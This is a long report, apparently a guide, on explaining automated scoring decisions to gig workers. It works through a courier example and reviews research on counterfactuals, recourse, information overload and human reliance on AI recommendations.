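Here x is the courier's present figures and x′ the changed ones. The courier needs two more points, so gains of a, b and c in on-time rate, acceptance rate and customer rating are enough if 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c is at least 2. Each of the three single changes already given (an on-time rate of 82, an acceptance rate of 77 or a customer rating of 100) meets this condition, and so does a mixture such as an on-time rate of 80 with an acceptance rate of 74. Raising the customer rating to 100 isn't feasible, because no courier can make every customer give full marks.

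Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the firm measures them. In raw points, the on-time change is smaller, at 4 against 7. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies, because otherwise the answer depends on the units. When they left out this step, one law student's suggested grade average was −1.6. Suppose on-time rates typically vary by 4 points across the fleet and acceptance rates by 10. The on-time change is then 4/4 = 1 and the acceptance change is 7/10 = 0.7, so the acceptance change is smaller.

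Neither figure measures the burden the change would place on the courier in money, time or risk. Barocas and colleagues argue that these burdens differ too much between people for any general scale to capture. Accepting more evening jobs may be easy for one courier and impossible for another with small children. The firm could find out by collecting details of couriers' private lives, but slightly better advice would not justify the intrusion.

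#### Who picks the answer

When several explanations are correct, whoever chooses one influences what the worker does next. A firm short of couriers for long trips can tell everyone below the cutoff to raise their acceptance rate. If customers are complaining about cold food, it can tell the same people to be more punctual. Both messages are true, but a courier who hears only about acceptance may start taking jobs on icy roads without learning that raising punctuality by four points would have had the same effect.

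*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on a single credit applicant and shows that their explanations vary widely. Barocas and colleagues describe how a lender could exploit the freedom to choose among explanations by telling an applicant how to qualify for its most profitable loan without mentioning a cheaper one.

The courier firm can avoid most of the problem by listing both practical options, or by giving couriers a small calculator to try their own combinations. Barocas and colleagues object that enough answers of this kind will reveal the whole model. That matters for a lender with a secret model, but couriers can work out the firm's weights from a single set of answers anyway.

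### Advice that does not work

#### Changes the worker cannot make

Counterfactuals usually assume that a person can change one input while the rest stay fixed, which is often false for couriers. Suppose the firm offers this courier 100 jobs a week, and the courier takes 70 and delivers 78% of them on time. The courier follows the advice and accepts seven more, but these are the distant jobs the courier used to turn down, and all seven arrive late. The acceptance rate rises to 77%, but the on-time rate falls to about 71% and the score drops from 78 to 76.6. The advice works only if about three-quarters of the extra jobs arrive on time.

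Attributions give even less assurance that a change will help. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) built lending models from three public datasets and gave each rejected applicant the four most important inputs, as American lenders commonly do. With a simple model on one dataset, 77% of the explanations from SHAP, a popular Shapley-based method, contained no input that the applicant could have changed alone to get the loan. Some of these failures were unavoidable, because no change would have helped 22% of the applicants and another 37% would have had to change several inputs. But 41% could have got the loan by changing one input, and SHAP listed such an input for only 23% of all rejected applicants.

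Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each input by the share of its feasible changes that would flip the decision. If the courier's rates can only rise, in whole points, 19 of the 22 possible on-time rates above 78 would flip it, as would 24 of the 30 possible acceptance rates, but only one of the ten possible customer ratings. This is a quick way to drop useless suggestions such as "improve your rating". The score doesn't predict whether the courier will succeed, because it treats reaching perfect punctuality as no harder than gaining one point.

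When a model is complex, telling people which way to change a factor can also mislead them. In one of Cheon and colleagues' models, the only change in income that would have got a loan for an applicant earning 4,100 a month was a fall of at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. A firm whose model behaves like this should repair it before explaining it.

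#### Cutoffs that move

The advice to reach 80 works only if 80 is still enough next week. Suppose the firm has 100 couriers and 70 early places, and exactly 70 couriers score above 80. It then tells ten others how to reach 80, and they all do. The original 70 still rank higher and fill every place, so the ten have worked harder without getting an early place.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this problem with data on loans and incomes. Following advice based on the old cutoff took effort but gave people hardly more chance of success than doing nothing. A higher target helped. In one setting, targets tailored to each person got 51% of the rejected applicants accepted, and one higher target for everybody did about as well with just over half the effort. The simulations assume everyone follows the advice perfectly, so the percentages are weak evidence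 about real couriers. The basic conflict doesn't depend on the simulations, though, because when places are limited, one person's success means another's failure.

Advice can go out of date even without competition, because many changes take months and firms retrain their models in the meantime. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that even methods designed to withstand such shifts become less reliable as conditions drift further. Wachter and colleagues have argued that a counterfactual should count as a promise, so that a person who makes the stated change gets the stated result. The courier firm could promise first choice to anyone who reaches 80 within the next four weeks. If it can't commit to that, it should say that the cutoff depends on other couriers' scores and put a date on its advice.

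### Similar past cases

The firm could instead show the courier a past decision about someone with nearly the same figures. It would choose a measure of similarity and search its records for the closest courier who got the other result. One colleague, with rates of 78, 77 and 90, scored 80.1 and chose first. The two couriers differ only in acceptance, so the lesson is easy to see, and the combination is clearly possible because a real person achieved it.

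Cases are good at exposing inconsistency. The Uber driver with two rate cards and the loan officer with two similar applicants could both see that something needed explaining without knowing anything about the model. But cases are much worse at conveying a rule. Another colleague, with rates of 90, 60 and 85, scored exactly 80 and also chose first, despite accepting fewer jobs than this courier. Someone who saw only that case would conclude that acceptance hardly matters.

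Choosing the case thus steers the worker, just as choosing the counterfactual does. Showing the case also exposes a colleague's record, and in a small depot the courier may recognize the colleague even with the name removed. Showing several cases on both sides of the cutoff would steer the worker less but expose more colleagues' records. It may be better to show the cases to a union representative bound to confidentiality than to the courier.

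### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can turn any of these explanations into a readable paragraph. If a formula produced the figures, the model only has to put them into words, and the firm can automatically check that the numbers in the text match the formula's output. The risk of error is greater when the language model also made the decision, because there is no formula to check the explanation against.

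Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether language models can give correct counterfactuals for their own decisions. In one task, seven models judged whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000. The researchers then asked each model what would have changed its answer, and gave it the altered case in a fresh session. They had also collected each model's answers for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would alter its answer.

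The models' suggestions usually worked, but the changes they proposed were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 explained what would make a house worth over $1.5 million, it described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models often proposed changes that were too small. On the income task, the share of suggestions that flipped the decision fell from 97% to 36%. A model making the first error would tell the courier to reach 100 on everything. A model making the second would suggest raising the on-time rate to 80, which gives a score of 79 and leaves the decision unchanged.

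Newer models may do better, but a firm shouldn't assume so, because the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. The firm can easily check the advice before sending it by running the decision again with the suggested change and seeing whether the result flips. If it does, the advice works, but the firm would need other tests to establish whether the stated reason produced the original decision.

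### Which kind suits which purpose

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that one counterfactual cannot serve both a worker who wants a better result next week and one who wants this week's result overturned. Advice for the future should mention only what the person can change, but a discrimination complaint depends on showing that something they can't change, such as race, would have altered the result. A firm that always reports the easiest change will never report such a factor. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the system, with help from a trained case worker.

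For plain mistakes in the data, they recommend letting people check their records, which is simpler than any of the five kinds of explanation. Suppose 22 of the courier's 100 deliveries were late, four of them because of a closed road. A list of the 22 deliveries would reveal the closure, but telling the courier to reach 82 would not. The firm would also have to decide how to treat the four. If it counts them as on time, the on-time rate becomes 82 and the courier reaches the cutoff. If it leaves them out, the rate is 78 out of 96, or 81.25, and the score of 79.6 still falls short.

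| What the worker wants to do | What to provide | For the courier | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a mistake in the data | The underlying records; an attribution shows where to look first | A list of the 22 late deliveries | The records omit the cause of a delay |
| Understand this week's result | Feature attribution | −4, −3 and +0.4 against the fleet average | Another comparison group gives another main reason |
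| Get a better result next time | Several counterfactuals, with a date | On-time rate of 82, or acceptance rate of 77 | The inputs affect each other, or the cutoff moves |
| Challenge unequal treatment | Similar past cases, and counterfactuals the worker chooses | Colleagues just above and below 80 | Selective choice of cases; colleagues' privacy |
| Negotiate the rule | Global rule | The three weights, the cutoff and how the firm counts a late delivery | Unreadable if the model is complex |
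| Read any of these quickly | Text from a language model, checked against the calculation | "You were two points short. Either of these changes would have been enough." | Fluent advice that does not flip the decision |

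## Set how much detail workers receive

The firm could send the courier all these explanations at once: the formula, the three contributions to the score, two ways to reach the cutoff and a list of late deliveries. Each is short, but together they make a page of figures for someone who may be reading between jobs. Extra detail usually helps people understand an automated decision about them if they have time to study it. It does less for their trust, and in two experiments, adding more to an explanation removed part of its benefit. The evidence favours giving a short reason first and the rest on request, but there is too little of it to support any particular word limit.

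### How an explanation can overload someone

Cognitive overload means receiving more information than one has the time and attention to process. The idea comes from cognitive load theory, which educational psychologists developed to explain why students struggle with material they could follow piece by piece. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and combining items takes more effort than reading them one after another. The courier can use "78 against a cutoff of 80" by comparing two numbers, but checking the score requires multiplying three rates by three weights, adding the results and comparing the total with the cutoff. The score with its cutoff and the full calculation each fit on a phone screen, so word count is only a rough guide to effort.

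More detail can also lower someone's opinion of a decision without overloading them. A courier who learns that slow restaurants count against the on-time rate may understand the rule and think it unfair. A shorter message would only hide the problem. Researchers can tell the two reactions apart by measuring understanding as well as approval. With more detail, understanding should fall if people are overloaded, but stay the same or rise if they object to what they have learned.

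### Two good explanations that work less well together

*Demystifying AI for the Workforce* (Yang, Lu and Cooke, 2026) reports the most direct test on workers, an experiment with 1,107 gig workers from a large Chinese food-delivery platform. The explanations were either counterfactual or factual (stating what produced the decision), and either local or global. For the courier firm, the four combinations might read as follows.

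| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Your on-time rate of 78 and acceptance rate of 70 left you two points below the cutoff. | Punctuality, acceptance and customer ratings decide who chooses shifts first. |
| Counterfactual | With an acceptance rate of 77 instead of 70, you would have chosen first. | Couriers just below the cutoff can often reach it by accepting more jobs. |

Workers were more willing to accept a decision when the explanation was counterfactual rather than factual, and when it was local rather than global. But when an explanation was both local and counterfactual, they were less willing to accept the decision than the two separate effects would predict. The researchers found the same pattern in a follow-up study with a simpler scenario and tighter procedures.

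Statisticians call this a negative interaction, and its size matters for what a firm should do:

acceptance = a + b × C + c × L + d × C × L

C is 1 for a counterfactual explanation and 0 for a factual one, L is 1 for a local explanation and 0 for a global one, and d is negative. Suppose acceptance starts at 4.0 on a seven-point scale, a counterfactual adds 0.5 and local detail adds 0.4. A local counterfactual would score 4.9 if there were no interaction (d = 0). With d at −0.3, it would score 4.6, still the highest of the four combinations. With d at −0.6, it would score 4.3, lower than a global counterfactual (4.5) or a local factual explanation (4.4). The firm should combine the two features if d is −0.3 and choose one of them if d is −0.6.

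According to the paper's abstract, the combination reduces the positive effects, which fits either case. Macquarie University's *TMI AI* (2026), an article based on interviews with two of the researchers, describes a drop in acceptance when platforms combine the two, which sounds more like the second case. Neither source gives the size of the effects, so they are a weak basis for a rule against ever combining the two.

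The team attributes the pattern to overload. Lu, one of the researchers, argues that the effort of analysing a penalty while imagining how to have avoided it outweighs the benefit. That is plausible for a rider between deliveries. But the abstract reports effects on acceptance and on workers' relations with management, and no measure of mental effort, so overload is best treated as an inference. The workers were also responding to hypothetical scenarios, which can't reproduce the traffic or the lost income. A worker who had really lost money might read a long explanation more carefully, or might have no time to read it.

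Workers who accepted the decision also reported better relations with the platform. The researchers chose which explanation each worker saw but could not choose who accepted the decision. Workers who already got on well with the platform may have been more willing to accept its decisions. Acceptance is also a doubtful goal, because people can accept a wrong decision.

In *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, published by the Journal of Management Studies, the team gives two examples of messages to Alex, a rider whose rating has fallen. In the version they advise against, the app attributes the drop to increased "latency in the downtown zone" and an acceptance rate that "deviated from the optimal algorithm". In the version they recommend, it tells Alex to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The first message is bad, but much of the problem is jargon. It also contains no counterfactual, so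 it doesn't illustrate the combination that did worse in the experiment.

The recommended message is easy to follow but gives no reason for the lower rating. If the rating fell because a restaurant kept Alex waiting, Alex would not know there was anything to dispute. The platform would get faster acceptances whether or not the restaurant caused the delay. A firm that cites overload to shorten its messages should therefore check that it isn't removing information workers need to make a complaint.

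### Disappointed people read more closely

An earlier experiment led to the advice that designers should give people neither too little information nor too much. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied an online course in which students graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted each grade to allow for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 students to one of three levels of transparency:

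- Low (39 students): one sentence saying that the grade came from their peers.
- Medium (34 students): a short paragraph saying that the software had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy, and naming the statistical method.
- High (30 students): the same paragraph, plus the original grade from each peer and the adjustments that led to the final grade.

The students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Students had also graded their own essays, and Kizilcec counted them as disappointed if they had given themselves over two points more than they received.

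| Transparency | Trust among disappointed students | Trust among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The level of transparency made no difference to students' average trust. Among disappointed students, trust was 0.7 points higher with the paragraph than with the single sentence. Adding the individual grades to the paragraph lowered their trust by almost a full point. Kizilcec concluded that transparency did not affect the other students, who had less reason to examine the explanation.

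This result comes from a small sample, as the published statistics imply that only about 15 disappointed students saw the fullest version. Kizilcec compared disappointed students with the others at each level but did not report a test of whether disappointed students' scores differed between the medium and high levels. The other students' scores also differed by almost half a point between the low and medium levels, which gives an idea of how much scores might vary by chance.

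The experiment also doesn't isolate the amount of information, because the paragraph described a procedure while the extra material showed students their own results. Kizilcec suggests that the individual grades may have confused students, who did report understanding less at the high level than at the medium one. But he also suggests that the grades may have reminded students of an outcome they resented. A student who sees that three peers gave an 8 and the software turned it into a 7 has a specific reason to object, and may be right to trust the system less.

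The paragraph that worked best was not especially clear. It referred to an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students could have checked. Kizilcec notes that it also presented the adjustment as a fair way to reduce bias, and that this framing may have been necessary for the positive response. If so, some of the gain in trust came from reassuring students rather than helping them understand the adjustment.

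The most useful finding for the courier firm is that people who get a worse result than they expected react differently from everyone else. Kizilcec proposes giving confused users more information about the procedure when the system violates their expectations. The firm could automatically send a full explanation to couriers who have just lost first choice of shifts, and a single line to those who have kept it. Couriers who get the single line should still be able to open the full explanation, since their records may contain errors too.

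### When more information seems fairer

Other experiments have found no harm from fuller explanations, and sometimes a benefit. For *Transparency Fallacy*, Mirbabaie, Langer and colleagues (2025) built a small work platform and recruited 234 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Over half did online platform work every day. Participants believed an algorithm had chosen up to three short surveys for them, although everyone received the same ones.

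One group saw only the list of surveys. Another also saw how long each would take and how many points it would earn. A third saw a pop-up about how the algorithm assigned and controlled work, and had to tick a box to confirm they had noted it. The last group received both kinds of information. Afterwards, all four groups rated the fairness of the system, the rewards and the information they received.

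| Information shown | Overall fairness (out of 7) | Fairness of rewards (out of 5) | Fairness of information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.76 | 3.48 | 3.17 |
| Time and points | 4.86 | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| How the algorithm works | 4.87 | 3.44 | 3.19 |
| Both | 4.95 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

Showing the time and points raised ratings of how fair the rewards were by about 0.4 points. The description of the algorithm had no clear effect on its own. People who saw both gave the highest average ratings on all three measures, but the differences across the four groups were statistically significant only for the fairness of rewards. They also finished slightly sooner on average than people who saw neither. These results show no sign of overload, and only weak evidence that showing both helped.

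The preference for facts about pay matches what Uber drivers asked for. The pop-up may also have failed because it used scientific terms such as "algorithmic matching", which Mirbabaie and colleagues acknowledge could have made it harder to understand. They aimed for 280 participants to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed small ones.

Nobody in the experiment lost a shift or a week's pay, and several participants who saw no explanation assumed that the allocation was fair. Kizilcec's results suggest that explanations make little difference to such people. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a courier who has just missed the cutoff than about one who is satisfied with the result.

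Two experiments on loan decisions are more encouraging. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, gave some participants the same explanations as others plus more, drawing on the factors the system considered, their importance and counterfactuals. According to Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, people given more information felt more fairly informed. In their own study of 267 people, explanations again made participants feel better informed, whether the loan was for a holiday or a home. But participants' comments also revealed a tension between giving people plenty of information and making sure everyone could understand it.

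These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Yang and colleagues. The loan studies measured whether people thought they had received adequate information, and adding information is a fairly direct way to improve that rating. The delivery workers reported whether they accepted the decision, and a courier could reject the firm's reasons even while agreeing that it had explained them thoroughly.

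### Understanding can rise without trust

Researchers can also test what people have understood instead of asking how they feel. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested how well people understood an algorithm that sorted applicants to a university master's programme. The algorithm weighted 15 attributes and added them up, much as the courier firm does with three. The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and most said they knew little or nothing about algorithms.

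Cheng and colleagues compared four displays with a plain list of the attributes. In the interactive displays, people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while in the static ones they browsed fixed examples. Half the displays also included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up. A quiz then asked participants to predict decisions and the effects of changes. People who saw only the list averaged 4.63 correct answers out of 12, and the table shows how the other groups differed from that average.

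| Display | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes | Difference in trust (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive, with calculation | 2.87 | 7.07 | 0.05 |
| Interactive, without calculation | 2.31 | 5.23 | 0.24 |
| Static, with calculation | 1.34 | 2.71 | 0.24 |
| Static, without calculation | 0.55 | 1.06 | 0.02 |

The interactive displays clearly improved understanding, but participants spent several more minutes using them and answering the quiz. None of the differences in trust was statistically significant. Some participants disliked the idea of a machine making such a decision, however well it worked. One wanted an interview to "sell my case to the admissions officer directly". A better explanation of the weights would not have answered that objection, and it may not satisfy a courier who wants to talk to a person.

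Participants who saw the calculation scored about one question higher than those who did not, but didn't rate their understanding any higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that seeing the complexity, or doing the extra mental work, may have made them less confident. If the courier firm only asked couriers whether a message was clear, it might drop a calculation that was helping them.

A worker in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of gig workers in India, thought workers would not understand the "maths" behind the app even if companies explained it. The admissions experiment is somewhat more encouraging. Participants with a degree scored higher, but Cheng and colleagues found no evidence that the displays helped them more than they helped those without one. However, participants could earn up to $3 extra for correct answers, which gave them more reason than a tired courier has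 to spend seven minutes on a calculator. None of them was waiting for an admissions decision, either.

Couriers would do better to spend those seven minutes once, when they join or when the firm changes the formula, than every week. Firms can explain much of what workers dispute without mathematics. In the Indian study, platforms could record a late start after a delay of only five minutes, and workers disagreed with this. A firm can state such a rule in one sentence, and detail about weights would not make up for leaving it out.

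### A short reason first, with detail on request

The usual remedy for overload is layered (or progressive) disclosure, in which the worker first sees a short reason and can then open a fuller one. Similarly, under the EU's Platform Work Directive, every worker gets a concise account and those who ask get a detailed one.

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) developed design principles of this kind after testing a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only the overall rating, on a meter. The other also coloured individual words to show how each affected the rating. Before using either version, the 74 people whose answers the researchers kept expected the detailed one to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly over which they would use again.

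Thirteen participants said distraction was one reason they preferred the simple meter, but a standard questionnaire on mental workload showed no difference between the versions. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough, but the result is still a reason not to treat every complaint about detail as evidence of overload. One participant would have minded the colours less if they could be turned off, which is roughly the option layered disclosure provides.

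Almost a quarter of those who preferred the simple version wrongly believed that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which scored words one at a time. Similarly, a courier who sees only a score of 78 may assume that the software accounted for the closed road. If the score ignores the reasons for a delay, the first layer should include that fact.

In a second study, Springer and Whittaker asked 12 students to think aloud as they used the program. Several wanted to see only the most important words. Four thought the colours contradicted the meter. One of them saw more green words than others in a passage the meter rated slightly negative. In the program's model, one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. Participants in the loan study by Schoeffer and colleagues also wanted different explanations to be consistent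 with each other.

The courier firm could easily create the same confusion, because the comparison group determines whether the courier's main problem is acceptance or punctuality. If the short message used one group and the detailed page used the other, the courier might reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong. The message and the page should use the same group.

It is unclear how many workers would open the second layer. The students in the second study clicked a button to see how the program had calculated the rating, but they were in a supervised session, so their clicks don't show what people do on their own. The courier firm could count how many couriers open the detail, separating those who missed the cutoff from those who reached it. A low count would be hard to interpret, because couriers might be satisfied, busy or convinced that reading more would change nothing.

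Until it has such figures, the firm should assume that many couriers will read only the first layer. That layer should state the result and the main reason, and include a way to report a mistake. It should also give the grounds for any suspension, because a courier who has lost all income should not have to search for them.

### The courier's message at three lengths

The first version has 22 words and could appear as a notification:

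> You will choose from the remaining shifts next week. Your score was 78 and first choice needed 80. Tap for the reasons.

This is enough for a courier who expected the result. It gives no cause, so a courier who is surprised by it will need the second version, which the firm could send automatically to anyone who has just dropped below the cutoff:

> You scored 78, and first choice of shifts required 80. You would have reached 80 if 82% of your deliveries had been on time instead of 78%, or if you had accepted 77% of jobs instead of 70%, with your other rates unchanged. The cutoff stays at 80 for the next four weeks. If a delivery was late for a reason we don't know about, you can tell us here.

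This message is both local and counterfactual, the combination that did less well with the Chinese delivery workers. The firm could shorten it by giving only one of the two options, but it would then be choosing which part of the job the courier should work on. Keeping both and sending the message after the shift seems better. The four-week promise is also worth including, as long as the firm can keep it.

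The third version is for a courier who wants to check the result or dispute it. Suppose that the firm counts restaurant delays as late and makes no exception for jobs turned down in bad weather:

> Your score is 0.5 × 78 (on-time rate) + 0.3 × 70 (acceptance rate) + 0.2 × 90 (customer rating) = 39 + 21 + 18 = 78. Couriers who score 80 or more choose first. A delivery is late if it arrives after the time we gave the customer, even if the restaurant caused the delay. Turning down a job lowers your acceptance rate, even if the road is icy. Below are your 22 late deliveries, with the times and any causes we recorded. Software calculated your score from these records. You can correct a record or ask for a review by contacting the person named at the end of the list, who can change the result.

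With its list of deliveries, this message is longer than most couriers will want to read every week. But it is the only version that could show a courier that four deliveries were late because of a closed road, or that couriers lose points for refusing an icy road. Some couriers may think less of the firm after reading it. If they object to losing points for avoiding ice, the firm should reconsider the rule before it shortens the message.

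## Judge whether an explanation will improve decisions or mislead

The longest of the courier's three messages names someone who can correct a delivery record. Suppose that person is a supervisor, and the firm's software recommends whether to accept each correction. The firm has to decide whether to explain these recommendations to the supervisor. In experiments, people who see a recommendation with an explanation decide, on average, only slightly better than people who see the recommendation alone. An explanation can help a lot if it makes the recommendation quick to check, but many explanations only make the recommendation more convincing, even when it is wrong.

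### The average benefit is small

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 33 studies from 27 articles (XAI stands for explainable AI). Participants in these studies made decisions that were either correct or incorrect. Haag took the difference in accuracy between groups and divided it by how much accuracy varied from person to person:

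effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, people given AI recommendations with explanations score about five points higher than people working alone, but less than one point higher than people given recommendations without explanations. The two comparisons draw on different sets of studies, so subtracting one figure from the other won't give an exact result. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from the recommendation itself. A firm that introduces an AI and its explanations together could easily credit the explanations with an improvement they did not cause.

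Even 0.09 may be too high an estimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for problems such as unclear random assignment and selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The low-risk figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07, and its interval included zero.

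Changing the type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and these differences could be due to chance. But the results varied between studies by more than chance would predict, mostly because of a few unusual studies. Haag suggests the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type. The analysis covers only accuracy, so it can't show whether explanations save time or teach people something they can use later.

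### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

An explanation can leave average accuracy unchanged while altering which mistakes people make. Researchers therefore look separately at what people do when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. For a decision with two possible answers, such as accepting or refusing a correction, they combine as follows:

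accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and o is the share of wrong ones that the person follows. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations about disputed deliveries and gets 80 right. The supervisor might respond in any of these ways:

| Explanation | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
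|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 72 + 10 = 82 |
| Convincing but hard to check | 95% | 70% | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| Easy to check | 95% | 30% | 76 + 14 = 90 |

The convincing explanation leaves the total at 82 correct decisions, but the supervisor now repeats 14 of the software's mistakes instead of 10. If the software were right 95 times out of 100, the same explanation would raise the total from 88 to almost 92. That would look like a success, even though the supervisor would catch fewer errors and the software alone would get 95 right.

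*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem in much of the earlier research, which tested AI systems far more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%, so the participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. To show that people and AI work well together, researchers need to find complementary performance, meaning that the two together beat either one alone.

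Judging reliance by results can also be unfair to the person deciding. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the AI counts as appropriate in the first case and a mistake in the second. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether people relied on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. That is a better test for predictions, such as which couriers will leave within a year. Judging by results works well enough for a disputed delivery, where someone can often establish what happened.

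### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and some saw an explanation as well. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for reviews and a short written argument for logic questions.

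On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%. Adding highlighted words as an explanation gave 88%, which was not significantly different. People and the AI together therefore did better than either alone, but the explanations did not add to that gain. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as they do for the supervisor in the second row of the table.

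The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

Better explanations didn't solve the problem. For some participants, one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases by hand, but these highlights worked no better than the automatic ones. The team also tried showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants then agreed with its uncertain answers less often but were no more accurate overall, perhaps because they still had to work out whether their doubts were justified. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked version called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.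 Supervisors could therefore tell a firm that they find explanations useful even if their decisions haven't improved.

Two experiments from 2026 broadly support these earlier findings. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined a judgement based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two judgements agreed. Participants who could see the two judgements agree followed the AI more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing them conflict made no difference. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people follow a mostly correct AI more often, not by helping them spot its errors.

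A supervisor could make the same mistake when a courier's location record agrees with the delivery time in the app. If both come from the same phone, a fault in the phone could make both wrong, so their agreement proves little.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reused the expert-written arguments from Bansal and colleagues' logic questions in a test with 80 people. Those who saw the arguments scored 55.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw explanations from a language model scored higher than both groups. With 20 people in each group, the seven-point gap is weak evidence that the expert arguments helped, and it gives no reason to think that Bansal and colleagues missed a large benefit.

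### Seeing the formula can hide an error

The courier firm could show its supervisor the whole scoring formula instead of an argument for each recommendation. Four experiments published in 2021 suggest that this can make it harder to notice a case the formula doesn't fit. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the courier's score. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The displays differed in whether they showed the model's weights and whether the model appeared to use two of the facts or all eight.

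People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they had understood it. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, participants saw ten ordinary apartments and then two strange ones, with features such as three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's predictions for the strange apartments were badly wrong, and participants who could see the weights corrected these errors less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, which used lower prices, gave the same result.

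Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought the extra detail might have distracted people from the unusual apartments. People might also have started from the model's price and adjusted too little. In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and the disadvantage did not appear. In the fourth, it disappeared when a message warned people that an apartment was unusual. Both results fit these causes, but neither shows which one mattered more.

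These participants were members of the public, and an experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. Even so, the two remedies are easy enough to copy. The courier firm could ask its supervisor to judge a disputed delivery before seeing the software's recommendation, and it could flag days with an unusual number of late deliveries. On the day of the road closure, a flag would probably be more useful to the supervisor than the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

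### Staff who override a model they understand

Experienced staff can have the opposite problem and reject good advice because they think they see what is wrong with it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied employees who decide how many products a fashion company sends to each of its stores. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, by Brown, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach. For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

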